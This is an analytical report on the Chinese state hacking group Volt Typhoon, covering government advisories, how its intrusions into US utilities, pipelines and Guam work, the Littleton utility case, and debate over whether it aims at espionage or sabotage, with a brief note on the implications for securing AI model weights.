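# Volt Typhoon and pre-positioning in infrastructure for use in a future crisis

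## What Volt Typhoon is and what pre-positioning means

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers who have broken into American power, water, transport and communications organisations. American agencies believe the group mainly wants to keep its access so that China could disrupt those services during a crisis or war with the United States. Gaining and keeping covert access to a network for later disruption is called pre-positioning. The Chinese government denies any involvement. Proof of a break-in does not settle the American claim, because the claim is about what the hackers intend to do with their access.

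The group became publicly known on 24 May 2023, when Microsoft (2023) described a campaign that had been running on Guam and elsewhere in the United States since mid-2021. Microsoft listed victims in communications, manufacturing, utilities, transport, construction, shipping, government, information technology and education. On the same day, the cyber agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued a joint warning about the group's methods, which Lostri (2023) summarised.

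Later evidence suggests an earlier start. In a February 2024 advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI reported signs that the hackers had kept access to some victims for at least five years, since early 2019 or before. This doesn't contradict Microsoft's date, because Microsoft had said that it could not see parts of the group's activity. The agencies found victims mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. Some were small organisations with weak security that served a larger organisation or an important place.

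*Silent Train* (2026), by the research team at the American telecommunications company Lumen, adds defence contractors, satellite operators, universities with military ties, railways, aviation and emergency services to the list. The team had notified hundreds of victims over three years. Its lead researcher told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, that nobody should treat those observations as a complete count.

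### One group, many names

Volt Typhoon has several names because each security company sees its own customers' networks, groups together the break-ins that look like one team's work, and names the group itself. In Microsoft's scheme, "Typhoon" marks a group that the company attributes to China, while "Tempest" marks one that is after money, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft, CrowdStrike Partner to Bring Clarity to Threat Actor Identities* (2025). Microsoft first called the group Dev-0391. CrowdStrike calls it Vanguard Panda, Secureworks uses Bronze Silhouette, Palo Alto Networks uses Insidious Taurus, Mandiant uses UNC3236, and Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, uses Voltzite. MITRE's *Volt Typhoon* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups, now also lists DazedToad.

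These names are not exact synonyms. MITRE cautions that organisations' definitions of a group may only partly overlap, and that they may disagree about particular activity. For example, analysts track Sylvanite as a separate set of hackers who break in and then pass the access to Volt Typhoon. Analysts may therefore differ on whether such a break-in counts as Volt Typhoon's work.

Marketing also plays a part, according to Just Security's *Call Them What They Are*, because a memorable name advertises the firm that coined it. In 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike began matching their lists of names and paired more than 80 groups, including Volt Typhoon. Just Security would replace the brand names with "People's Liberation Army", meaning China's armed forces. That is more specific than the 2024 advisory, which called the hackers "state-sponsored" without naming a military unit.

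### How an intruder gets in and stays in

A water utility has two kinds of computer system. Its IT network consists of the office computers, accounts and servers that handle email, billing and personnel files. Its operational technology, or OT, consists of the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and chemical dosing systems. Damage to the IT network is expensive but may well leave the water flowing, while someone who controls the OT can shut the water off.

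The office network should have no connection to the systems that control the pumps, but engineers want live readings at their desks, suppliers service equipment remotely, and staff may sign in to both sides with the same account. An intruder could use any of these to get from the office network to the controls, so a break-in on the office side matters even if the hackers never touch a pump. As examples of what hackers could do once they reach the controls, CISA mentioned tampering with the cooling of server rooms and disrupting energy and water controls.

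Volt Typhoon usually enters a network through an edge device, which is internet-facing equipment such as a router, firewall or remote-access gateway. Employees need these devices to connect from outside, so strangers can reach them too, and a software flaw may let a stranger in. In the intrusions Microsoft studied, the hackers first took over a security device made by Fortinet. They then extracted the password of an account the device used on the victim's network and tried it on other machines.

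After that they mostly live off the land, which means using a system's built-in tools and valid accounts instead of malware. For instance, Windows includes a tool for setting up a new domain controller, the server that checks everybody's password. The tool produces installation files that contain the usernames and a scrambled form of each password. The hackers run the tool, copy the files out of the network (exfiltration), and try to unscramble the passwords on their own computers, where no one can watch.

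A virus scanner has little to catch because the tool is Microsoft's own and the account belongs to a real employee. Defenders have to look for odd behaviour, such as an administrator signing in from an unfamiliar address. The hackers make that harder by sending their traffic through a relay network of hijacked devices, which hides where the traffic comes from. MITRE notes that many of these devices are in the same area as the victim, so the address may not look foreign. One such network, the KV Botnet, consisted mainly of vulnerable Cisco and Netgear routers, according to the FBI.

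Persistence is an intruder's continued ability to return to a network. Volt Typhoon gets it chiefly from working passwords, so a utility that repairs the flaw in its firewall has not shut the hackers out unless it also changes the passwords they hold. Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. The five years in the 2024 advisory are a dwell time and do not imply constant activity. An intruder who signs in twice a year to check that a password still works can have the same dwell time as one who reads email on the network every day.

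### Espionage, preparation and attack

Suppose that a hacker has stolen an administrator's password at the water utility.

If the hacker is a spy, they use the password to open the file server, read the supply contract with a nearby naval base, copy the engineering drawings and leave.

A hacker preparing an attack uses the same password to find out which office computers can reach the pump controls. The hacker returns every few months to check that the password still works, steals new ones if the staff have changed theirs, and otherwise leaves the systems alone. This gives the hacker's employer the option of doing harm later.

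In an attack, someone signs in with that password, opens the control screen and stops the pumps.

Until sabotage begins, a utility's records may look much the same whether an intruder is there to spy or to prepare an attack. In both cases, an administrator's account signs in, lists some machines and copies some files. The theft of files doesn't prove that the purpose is spying, because a saboteur needs drawings and passwords too. MITRE says Volt Typhoon browses facilities data such as construction drawings. A government can also acquire access for spying and decide years later to use it for sabotage, and the decision itself would not change anything in the records.

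American military doctrine reflects the same overlap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018) uses one term, "cyberspace exploitation", for both gathering intelligence and the enabling steps that prepare for future military operations. It puts attack in a separate category and treats it as a use of weapons. Officials call the preparatory part alone "cyber operational preparation of the environment", which The Cipher Brief's *Defending Against a Digital Storm* explains as placing capabilities in key systems ahead of a conflict. An investigator looking at a server sees only actions, not the purpose this term describes.

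Analysts have disagreed about this group's aims. Malpedia, a reference database, includes descriptions from two companies in its entry *Volt Typhoon*. Secureworks had seen the hackers target government and defence organisations and concluded that they were after intelligence. Microsoft judged that they were developing the ability to disrupt communications, although it also expected them to spy. The NSA (2024) later stated that the group's choice of targets and behaviour did not fit traditional espionage. But Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, call the activity a long-running espionage campaign in the same sentence in which they report the assessment that it was pre-positioning.

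Salt Typhoon, a different Chinese group from Volt Typhoon, broke into American telephone carriers and collected very detailed information. Few people dispute that this was espionage, and War on the Rocks treats it as a classic case on a remarkable scale. A carrier that finds intruders has reason to ask whether they are spying or preparing for sabotage. If they are spying, the carrier urgently needs to learn what they took and whose calls they could follow, while the threat of sabotage makes it important to know what they could switch off and whether the carrier could run its equipment by hand.

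Analysts cannot observe a purpose directly, so they grade their confidence in such judgments as low, moderate or high, depending on how well the evidence supports them. The grade does not measure the size of the danger, and even a high-confidence judgment can be wrong. In 2023, Microsoft had "moderate confidence" in its judgment about disrupting communications between the United States and Asia. Nine months later, the American agencies had "high confidence" in a different judgment, about using office networks as a route to OT in several sectors. The higher grade therefore does not mean that Microsoft's claim had become more certain.

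### Why Guam and Taiwan matter

Guam is a small American island territory in the western Pacific. The United States has a major military presence there, as Bajak (2023) noted in *China-backed hacker group called 'Volt Typhoon'*, an Associated Press report on Microsoft's disclosure. Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it and has not ruled out taking it by force. If China blockaded or invaded Taiwan and the United States chose to intervene, many of the American ships and aircraft would pass through Guam or draw supplies from it.

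Armed forces depend heavily on civilian services. Bases buy electricity and water, cargo moves through commercial ports, and orders travel partly over commercial lines. Demarest (2024) wrote in *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF's Mahlock says* that attacks on food and water delivery, health care and defence contracting could hamper an American military response. On this reading, a water company on Guam is a useful target because it supplies military personnel. Lumen's later findings are consistent with this. It saw the group target Hawaii, California and Texas most, and its researchers linked the choice of victims to possible crises in the Indo-Pacific.

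The geography is weaker evidence of sabotage than it may look, because Guam is also where a spy would go to learn about American forces in the Pacific. The link to Taiwan is partly an inference. In the central judgment of the 2024 advisory, the agencies wrote of "a major crisis or conflict with the United States" without naming a place. Just Security and Bamber and Shelley name Taiwan, which is the most obvious candidate.

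### The question for AI developers

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that it learned in training. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing power, but whoever copies the finished weights can run the model without repeating that work. (Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, copies some of the ability without taking the weights, and needs no break-in.)

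Hackers were able to stay inside American utilities for five years, so a state might be able to keep access to an AI developer in the same way and wait for a model worth stealing. Such an intruder would combine the types above, stealing information like a spy but having a saboteur's reason to wait for the right moment.

### Timeline

- 24 May 2023: Microsoft and the cyber agencies of five countries disclose Volt Typhoon.
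- December 2023: The FBI, with a court's authorisation, disrupts the KV Botnet.
- 7 February 2024: CISA, the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies publish their advisory on pre-positioning.
- August 2024: Researchers report that the group exploited a flaw in Versa Director, a network management product.
- 10 April 2025: The Wall Street Journal reports on remarks by Chinese officials at a closed meeting with Americans in 2024.
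- 23 April 2026: CISA and foreign partners issue a warning about Chinese networks of hijacked devices.
- 28 October 2026: Lumen publishes its findings on Silent Train, the group's newer relay system.

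## What the government advisories found and how they infer intent

In May 2023, Microsoft talked about disruption by Volt Typhoon, while governments described the group's techniques and left its purpose open. In February 2024, after investigating break-ins at several victims, CISA, the NSA and the FBI published their own, firmer judgment of the group's purpose.

### May 2023: techniques and one guarded judgment

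Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that Volt Typhoon was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. But it also described the group as one that typically spies, and thought the behaviour it had seen suggested a plan to spy and stay unnoticed for as long as possible. Microsoft explained at length how the hackers stole passwords and disguised their traffic, but not how it reached its judgment about a crisis. That judgment presumably relied heavily on the group's choice of victims on Guam, since Microsoft did not describe any attempt to reach industrial controls.

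The governments were more reserved and offered no view on what the hackers wanted. Their joint advisory of the same day, CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*, lists commands, file names and log entries that might help defenders detect the group. The agencies credited private companies with finding the activity in American infrastructure, and warned that the hackers could use the same methods elsewhere in the world. They also told defenders not to treat a matching command as proof of a break-in, because administrators use the same commands for legitimate work.

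MeriTalk reported that Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, began her statement on the advisory with China's long record of stealing intellectual property and sensitive data, the familiar complaint about Chinese hacking.

### February 2024: what the investigators had seen

The CISA advisory of 7 February 2024 draws on a different kind of evidence, the logs and servers of infrastructure organisations that Volt Typhoon had entered. Staff from the American agencies examined these during incident response, which means investigating a break-in and getting the intruder out. At one organisation, they found signs of the original break-in in the crash records of an unpatched Fortinet firewall. In another incident, the command history of a domain controller showed that the hackers had been saving records of successful sign-ins, apparently to learn who normally used which machine. The agencies concluded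 that the activity from May 2023 was part of a broader campaign.

One victim noticed strange attempts to sign in to its cloud accounts while the hackers were in its network. Investigators looked into the attempts but reported no definite link to Volt Typhoon.

In the advisory, the agencies assessed with high confidence that the hackers were placing themselves in IT networks so that they could move into OT and disrupt it. They gave no confidence level for their sentence about a major crisis or conflict with the United States. They wrote only that they were "concerned about the potential" for China to use the access, so the advisory is not a high-confidence forecast of attacks in a war.

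Only the American agencies made the high-confidence judgment. Their partners in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-signed the document to pass on the warning, and three of the four added an assessment of the risk to their own countries. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure, but expected Canada to be hurt too if American services failed, because so many systems cross the border. The Australian and New Zealand agencies said only that infrastructure in their countries could be vulnerable to similar activity. None of these statements mentions a Volt Typhoon victim outside the United States. On its website, the Australian government introduces the CISA advisory by saying the hackers "may be positioning" themselves, which is softer than the American text.

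### How a typical intrusion runs

The group adapts to each victim, but the agencies saw the same general pattern in most of the break-ins they identified.

Before breaking into a network, the hackers study its layout and defenses, how its users normally behave and which employees run it. They read the victim's own website and use search engines that index internet-connected devices. In some cases, they may have drawn on what they knew about staff habits to avoid using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a sign-in is more likely to set off an alert.

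Volt Typhoon's hackers then get in through an edge device. They often use a flaw that the manufacturer has fixed but the victim hasn't patched, although they can also find flaws that nobody has reported. After that, they prefer to connect through the victim's remote-access service, where their traffic looks like an employee's.

Volt Typhoon next needs an administrator's account. The hackers may exploit another flaw to raise their privileges, or find a password stored on the edge device. At one victim, the firewall held the login details of a domain administrator account, which can generally control the organisation's Windows machines.

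With such an account, the hackers can reach the domain controller and copy its database of usernames and scrambled passwords. Windows locks the database file while the server is running, so they use Windows to take a snapshot of the disk and then copy the file from the snapshot. The agencies advise any organisation that finds Volt Typhoon to assume the hackers have taken this file and to reset every user's password.

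The hackers then often look for a way to reach the control systems, known as operational technology (OT). The agencies saw them try manufacturers' default passwords on OT equipment that belonged to the same Windows domain as the office computers. In some cases the stolen database gave them accounts that worked on OT. In some cases they could have reached a facility's surveillance cameras. The agencies confirmed one case in which the hackers moved into a control system and could have moved from there to a second.

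Then they do very little. They look around from time to time and renew their passwords.

The most detailed example is a water and wastewater organisation that CISA and its partners did not name. Over nine months the hackers moved from the remote-access service to a file server, a domain controller, a database management server and finally a server that managed the organisation's virtual machines. This last server was adjacent to the OT. The hackers listed the connections saved there in PuTTY, a common program for signing in to other machines. These included water treatment plants, wells, an electrical substation and network security devices. PuTTY had also stored some passwords in readable form. The agencies concluded that the hackers potentially had access to all of these systems, but did not report that anyone had opened a connection to a pump.

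The advisory contains only a few figures on how long the intrusions last. Besides the footholds of at least five years in some networks, the agencies reported that the hackers had probably copied the password database from three of one victim's domain controllers within four years, and had copied another victim's database twice in nine months. In one network, a partner company saw them collecting passwords at regular intervals.

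### From behaviour to intent

The agencies published no intercepted message about the purpose of all this. They inferred it from what the hackers did, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The group breaks into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, some of them small ones that matter mainly because of whom they serve.
2. Once inside, it takes little apart from passwords.
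3. It comes back over several years to renew those passwords.
4. It looks for ways into OT and collects documents about it.
5. People who wanted information would not behave like this, and people who were preparing to disrupt services would.
6. So the group is preparing to disrupt services.

CISA and its partners compressed the crucial fifth step into their remark that the group's targets and behaviour did not fit traditional espionage.

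There are two serious alternatives to pre-positioning. The hackers might be spies, or they might be mapping for contingencies, meaning that a military staff wants to know which American services it could disrupt in case its leaders ask, but makes no standing preparations to do it. Such a staff would want network diagrams but would have less use for passwords that still work in three years.

The choice of targets is weaker evidence of intent to disrupt than it sounds. The agencies drew their observations from incident response at critical infrastructure organisations, so the victims they describe would be of that kind whatever else the group targeted. Microsoft's list of victims also included manufacturers and educational institutions, and Lumen later found defence contractors and universities with military ties, where spying is the obvious explanation. Breaches of communications companies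 don't help much to distinguish the two motives, because spies have always wanted access to those companies. The small utilities are harder to explain as spying. A spy might enter one to learn how much power a base draws, or to find a route to a larger customer, but it is not obvious why that should take years.

The hackers appear to have taken some data. The agencies endorsed industry reports that the group goes quiet after stealing passwords and does not exfiltrate data, but in the same advisory they described hackers collecting sensitive files from a victim's file server, packing them into several archives and probably sending them out of the network. The files included diagrams and documents about relays, switchgear and the software operators use to supervise a plant. Bamber and Shelley classify the whole Volt Typhoon case as data theft and hijacking. The agencies say the group mainly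 collects information that would help it cause physical effects later, and switchgear diagrams fit that description. But someone who was only mapping the infrastructure would take them too, and so might someone who wanted to copy American equipment.

The hackers delete selected log entries and favour built-in commands that Windows often does not record under its default settings, as the agencies had warned in CISA's May 2023 advisory. A lack of log entries can therefore mean that the hackers did little or that the record is missing. Investigators can partly get around this because the log entries that reveal a copied password database tend to survive longer than most other traces. But if reading documents leaves no lasting trace, this could make the hackers look more interested in passwords, and less interested in documents, than they really were.

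The hackers took new copies of the password database, which is good evidence that they expected to need their access later, because an old copy loses value as staff change their passwords and making a new one carries some risk of discovery. This counts against the idea that they were only mapping the network. It is much weaker evidence that they planned sabotage rather than long-term spying, since a spy also needs a current password to read next year's files. The agencies would reply that a spy uses the access in the meantime, and that they saw little sign of this, subject to the doubts about the logs.

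The hackers' interest in operational technology (OT) is the best evidence against espionage as the motive. A spy can learn a great deal about a water utility from its file server, and would rarely have reason to try default passwords on its control equipment. But the agencies reported only one confirmed case of movement into a control system, and described access to other OT only "in certain instances". They did not say at what share of victims they saw any interest in OT, so an outsider can't tell whether their judgment about the whole campaign is based on dozens of networks or mostly on a few.

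The observations are more persuasive together. Espionage can explain the renewed passwords but not easily the attempts on control equipment, and mapping can explain the diagrams but not why the hackers kept renewing passwords for years. Preparation for disruption explains all three. If the cases the agencies describe are typical, this is a reasonable basis for their conclusion about the group. It does not establish the purpose of each break-in, since the same hackers could spy on a defence contractor and keep a way into a water plant. It also does not show whether China has decided to disrupt anything. A government may keep an option open for years and never use it, which is compatible with the agencies' high-confidence assessment.

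### What the agencies have not made public

In the advisory, the agencies wrote of "multiple" victim organisations but did not count or name them, though a utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, later came forward. Private research suggests the number is large. Kapko reported in October 2026 that the group had used its newer relay system to get into hundreds of infrastructure networks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cited sources who said Energy Department facilities were among those affected.

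The agencies said the hackers had kept access to "some" victims' networks for at least five years, but they didn't say how many, or how many victims there were in total. They also didn't say how many break-ins defenders had caught within weeks, so a utility can't use the advisory to estimate how long such intruders usually keep access.

No government has published an order to attack, and the remarks that Chinese officials reportedly made to Americans in Geneva in 2024 were ambiguous.

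The agencies have not reported any software built to destroy data or equipment. The hacking tools they described steal passwords, scan networks or carry hidden traffic. This would be stronger evidence of espionage if Volt Typhoon relied on malware, but it does not, as the FBI and its partners stressed in a fact sheet for executives. Someone who has signed in as the operator can stop a pump the same way the operator does. A long or widespread outage would probably take more preparation. The public evidence includes stolen diagrams that would be useful for such preparation, but there is no sign that anyone has rehearsed an attack.

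### The threat assessments of 2025 and 2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, publishes an Annual Threat Assessment. It gives the agencies' collective view of the dangers facing the country but includes little of the evidence.

ODNI's *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025) names Volt Typhoon and describes it as China's campaign to gain access to critical infrastructure for attacks during a crisis or conflict. The report states this earlier judgment as fact, without giving a confidence level or explaining the reasoning.

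The analysts added a motive that is missing from the 2024 advisory. If Beijing believed that a major conflict with Washington was imminent, they wrote, it could consider aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure and military assets. The aim would be to deter American military action by slowing decisions, causing panic and hindering troop movements. On this account, an attack may come before the fighting starts, while China still hopes to keep the United States out.

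The 2026 edition, which the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March, does not name Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, but it does say that both China and Russia are continuing their pre-positioning efforts. It calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, private and infrastructure networks, and repeats that China has shown it can get into American infrastructure, for espionage and for advantage in a conflict.

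The U.S. Intelligence Community's most specific forecast is that if the United States intervened in a conflict over Taiwan, Chinese cyber attacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport. The analysts also judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, had no fixed timetable for unification and would prefer to achieve it without force.

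The forecast has two conditions, a conflict over Taiwan and an American decision to join it. Given those conditions, it is firmer than the 2025 text, in which Beijing only "could consider" such attacks. It is also narrower, covering transport but not communications, energy or water, the other sectors in which the agencies had found most of the victims. The analysts did not say how long a recovery would take. This matters for military purposes because a ten-day delay at a port could make a shipment of ammunition useless, even if the port then recovered completely.

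Several critics thought the 2026 US Annual Threat Assessment understated the threat. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, gave its cyber analysis a strong grade overall but complained that it hedged on specific operations already under way. BISI, a British research institute, argues in a paper also titled *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* that leaving out Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon was a significant omission that understates the danger.

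Emilio Iasiello, a long-serving intelligence analyst, defended the assessment in OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*. He argued that a public document of this kind sets priorities among many threats and does not need to name hacking groups. Companies that need to know about Volt Typhoon get briefings through other channels, he said, and everyone else can read the advisories. He also pointed out that nobody has tied China to destructive cyber attacks, whereas Russia has attacked Ukraine's power grid.

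Iasiello is probably right that the missing name is weak evidence of what the analysts believe, especially as they kept the sentence on pre-positioning. His argument doesn't explain why ODNI printed the name a year earlier. None of the public documents gives a reason for the change, and it would be a mistake to read it as a retraction.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that China experts considered the assessment's judgment that the Chinese military was not planning an assault on Taiwan by 2027 to be faulty. If they are right, the conditions for the transport forecast could arise sooner than the assessment implies.

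In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi think China's hacking gives it leverage in peacetime as well as the means to cause havoc in a war. If the leverage comes from American leaders knowing that their infrastructure is exposed, the public warnings may have given China some of what it wanted. But that explanation is hard to reconcile with the hackers' efforts to stay hidden.

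## Case reports from utilities, ports and telephone carriers

Nearly all of Volt Typhoon's victims have stayed silent. The exception is the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments in Massachusetts. According to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*, no other utility would talk to its reporters about a Chinese break-in. Littleton is therefore the case people usually cite, although published accounts disagree on several points that affect what it proves.

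### Littleton: how the utility found out

On a Friday afternoon in November 2023, the week before Thanksgiving, a caller from the FBI told Nick Lawler, the general manager, that his utility was one of about 200 infrastructure organisations that Volt Typhoon had entered. The caller then asked him to click on a link in his personal email. Lawler suspected a scam, as the American Public Power Association, the trade body for community-owned utilities, tells the story. He rang the FBI's local office himself and still had doubts until federal agents arrived on Monday. (The use of a personal address was probably deliberate, since hackers with an administrator's password may be able to read office email.)

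Lawler also couldn't see why the federal government would care about Littleton. The town has about 10,000 residents. Its utility owns no power stations and isn't part of the bulk electric system, the high-voltage network that moves power between regions.

None of the published accounts explains how the FBI knew about the break-in. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, gave a partial answer for the campaign as a whole when he told Congress that government and industry had discovered and confirmed the intrusions by combining foreign intelligence with what companies could see (Joyce, 2024, *Joyce Written Statement*). That would explain how the FBI could have a list of 200 victims when at least one of them had noticed nothing. It also means that some of the evidence comes from intelligence sources that the public can't examine.

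Fortunately, Littleton had begun installing sensors on its OT a month or two before the call, under a programme run by the trade body and the Department of Energy. The sensors came from the security company Dragos, and their records helped to show when and where the hackers had moved. In its case study, Dragos reports that the hackers used Windows file sharing and remote desktop connections to move between machines "close to" the utility's OT. Dragos wrote the case study to sell its product, but this claim is modest, and the company does not say that anyone operated a valve or a breaker.

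SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* gives the best-known figure from the case. Dragos told the magazine that the hackers had been in the network since February 2023, which is at most 289 days before the FBI's call. The total passes 300 only if it includes the month or so after the call, when federal investigators, with Lawler's permission, left the hackers in place to study them. Excluding that period, the dwell time was about nine months. Microsoft and five governments had publicly described the group's methods in May, almost six months before anyone told Littleton that the hackers were in its network.

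### How the hackers got in and how Littleton got them out

The hackers came in through a firewall. The trade body says a contractor managing the utility's security had not finished installing a patch, and MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, which summarises a Dark Reading article, describes the flaw as a year old. But in Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*, Lawler calls it a zero-day, meaning a flaw that has no patch yet. It may have been a zero-day earlier, but it wasn't one when the hackers arrived if a patch was already available. The difference matters because anyone who scans the internet for unpatched firewalls can find a year-old flaw, whereas hackers tend to save a zero-day for a target they care about.

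CBS News reports that they then used stolen login details and no malware, as is usual for the group.

To remove the intruders, Littleton rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help and isolated the important parts from one another, which cost more than $50,000. Three months after the FBI's call, CISA published advice that victims should disconnect from the internet, change every password, and reset twice the password of a built-in Windows account that secures everyone else's sign-ins. Windows keeps that account's last two passwords, so the old one might still work for a hacker after a single reset. If investigators want to watch the intruders for a while, as they did in Littleton, CISA says a victim can quietly limit what the stolen accounts can do instead of closing them.

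It's unclear whether anything had stopped the hackers from reaching the controls. The trade body says the network was flat, meaning that someone with an administrator's password could get to all of it, and Dragos lists the mixing of office and OT traffic among the utility's problems. But the MITRE summary says that network segmentation, the division of a network into separate zones, kept the hackers out of the OT. If the network really was flat, the hackers had months to reach the controls and did not. That would fit someone saving the access for later, but also a spy with no interest in the equipment. If segmentation blocked them, their absence from the OT is little evidence of what they wanted.

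### Did they take data?

Dragos told SecurityWeek that the hackers collected data on Littleton's OT and "were aiming to exfiltrate" operating procedures and information on the layout of the grid, which leaves open whether they succeeded. But The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* reported that Dragos had found evidence of exfiltration, and the case study mentions compromised information, none of it sensitive customer data. Some technical files probably left the network. Dragos said there was much it couldn't share because of continuing law enforcement operations. It was more definite about other victims, saying it had seen the group copy geographic data on energy systems from their networks.

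This and the agencies' own example of OT diagrams count against the statement in the February 2024 advisory that the group does not exfiltrate data. The statement is wrong as a general claim about Volt Typhoon, but CyberScoop repeated it in its news report on the advisory, and the chair of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that year said the hackers were "not trying to steal data".

The agencies' claim may be true in a narrower sense, if they meant only the kinds of data that spies and thieves usually want, such as emails, customer records and designs worth copying. According to Boston 25 News' *Notorious Chinese hacking company went nearly a year undetected in Littleton utility*, the utility reported no loss of customer data. Alternatively, the hackers may copy a batch of technical files early on and then do almost nothing for months except make sure their passwords still work. An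 investigator whose logs covered only the later months would report in good faith that they took nothing. Knowing when files were taken from each victim would help to decide between these explanations, but neither Dragos nor the agencies have published those dates.

The hackers do steal data, so spying can't be ruled out on the grounds that they don't. The kind of data they steal is better evidence that they are preparing for sabotage. A saboteur needs a map of the grid, which shows which substation feeds which streets, and the operating procedures, which show what staff will do when something fails. A spy interested in a military base might want them too, but Littleton is not a major supplier to any base.

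### Why Littleton?

Tim Haugh, a retired general who led the NSA and US Cyber Command until April 2025, told CBS News that Littleton offered China no economic advantage or foreign intelligence, so the access could be valuable only in a crisis or conflict. He said trouble at home would then distract the United States and tie up resources it needed in the Pacific.

Haugh assumes that the hackers chose Littleton, but they may only have been looking for a certain model of firewall. By his own estimate, China is probably scanning millions of devices across the United States every day, and a group that tries every unpatched firewall of one model will get into some places it never set out to target. In early 2024, however, Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, described the group's targets in telecommunications and electricity as strategic and "not a spray and pray" (Fortune, 2024). Yet Fortune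 also reported that Dragos had seen the group go after electricity companies in Africa the previous August, and those have no obvious connection to an American war effort. Perhaps the hackers enter whatever they can and then decide which access is worth keeping. They stayed in Littleton for nine months and collected files about the grid, so they seem to have thought it worth some effort once they were in.

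Haugh's distraction theory also depends on how many towns were targeted, since a water failure in one town of 10,000 people would not delay a fleet. Failures in 200 towns in the same week might at least distract the president. Judging whether Littleton was part of such a plan therefore requires knowing about the other names on the FBI's list, and the public knows almost nothing about them.

The case shows that Volt Typhoon could enter a small American utility, stay undetected for most of a year and get near its controls. It doesn't show how long the hackers usually stay in a network or how often they look for OT. Littleton is also probably not a typical victim, because it had new sensors, a manager willing to talk and a good outcome. Utilities that never detected the hackers can't report what happened. But later reporting suggests that many organisations have had similar trouble. Lumen alone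 notified hundreds of victims, and Jones (2026) reported in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* that court records list power companies and the Energy Department among the targets of a Chinese campaign.

Lawler believes the attack was "for some event in the future". He is a good witness to what happened in his network, but he probably learned about the attack's purpose from the federal agents who came to his office, so his opinion shouldn't count as separate evidence for theirs.

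### A pipeline company

A less famous case is better evidence of intent. In its annual review for 2025, Dragos (2026) describes how Voltzite, its name for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon, got into the operations of American midstream pipelines, which carry oil and gas from producing areas towards refineries and distributors. The hackers entered through cellular gateways, small devices that connect remote equipment to the mobile phone network. They then moved to engineering workstations, the computers engineers use to set up control equipment. They manipulated the software on those workstations to extract configuration files and alarm data, and investigated which operating conditions would trigger a shutdown.

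Pipelines have protective systems that stop the flow when, for instance, the pressure gets too high. Someone who knows the exact trigger might be able to shut down a pipeline by creating that condition or faking the reading. A saboteur could use the files from Littleton to choose where to strike, and these files to help work out how. Dragos responded by moving the group up to Stage 2 of the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, a scale for attacks on industrial systems. At Stage 2, intruders can develop and test an attack on particular equipment.

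Ordinary spies have no obvious reason to study shutdown conditions. Stealing alarm data alone would be weaker evidence, because Dragos has seen another group, Azurite, take it from industrial companies too. Still, learning how to cause a shutdown falls short of rehearsing one. Dragos's account also calls for caution because the company did not name the pipeline operator or publish the logs in its announcement, it sells protection against exactly this threat, and its Voltzite may not be quite the same set of people as the government's Volt Typhoon.

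According to the same review, while Dragos was responding to incidents at American electric and water utilities, it saw Sylvanite, the group that passes its access to Voltzite, exploit flaws in Ivanti remote-access equipment and copy login details. A utility that catches Sylvanite in the first days of a break-in will see a quick, fairly noisy theft of passwords and may not suspect that they are meant for another group that intends to wait for years.

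### Guam

Guam's strategic value is much more obvious than Littleton's, but far less is public about the intrusions there. CISA and its partners confirmed that Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of infrastructure organisations on the island, but did not say which sectors they were in, how long the hackers stayed or what they took.

American bombers and submarines operate from bases on Guam, which share the island with civilian power, water and telephone companies. Guam's power utility can't import electricity from neighbours after a failure, as mainland utilities often can, and a replacement transformer has to come by sea or air. Bases generally have generators and military satellite links, so a blackout would be more likely to slow them than to stop them.

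*Taking a Bigger Byte* (Lin, 2026), testimony to the commission that advises Congress on China's economy and security, argues that moving an army is mostly a logistics problem. Joseph Lin, who heads the cyber company Twenty Technologies, expects China to aim for "selective paralysis" in a crisis, causing just enough trouble at ports, fuel depots and telephone companies to delay decisions and the movement of forces.

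Guam and Littleton may also call for different responses. Lonergan and Poznansky (2025), in *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, distinguish attacks on what the armed forces need from attacks meant to frighten civilians. If China had decided to fight the United States over Taiwan, they argue, little would deter it from attacking what the armed forces need, so the better response to that threat is backup systems and repair. China might hesitate to attack civilians because blackouts in American towns could make the public angrier and more willing to fight. On that view, China is more likely to use its access on Guam in a war than its access in Littleton.

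### Ports and cranes

There is less evidence for ports. Axios' *Beijing's hackers are playing the long game* lists them among Volt Typhoon's targets but does not name one. The best-known named case is the Port of Houston, which reported in September 2021 that it had fought off an attack that August with no effect on its operations. Jen Easterly of CISA told a Senate committee that she believed a foreign state was responsible, but she did not say which.

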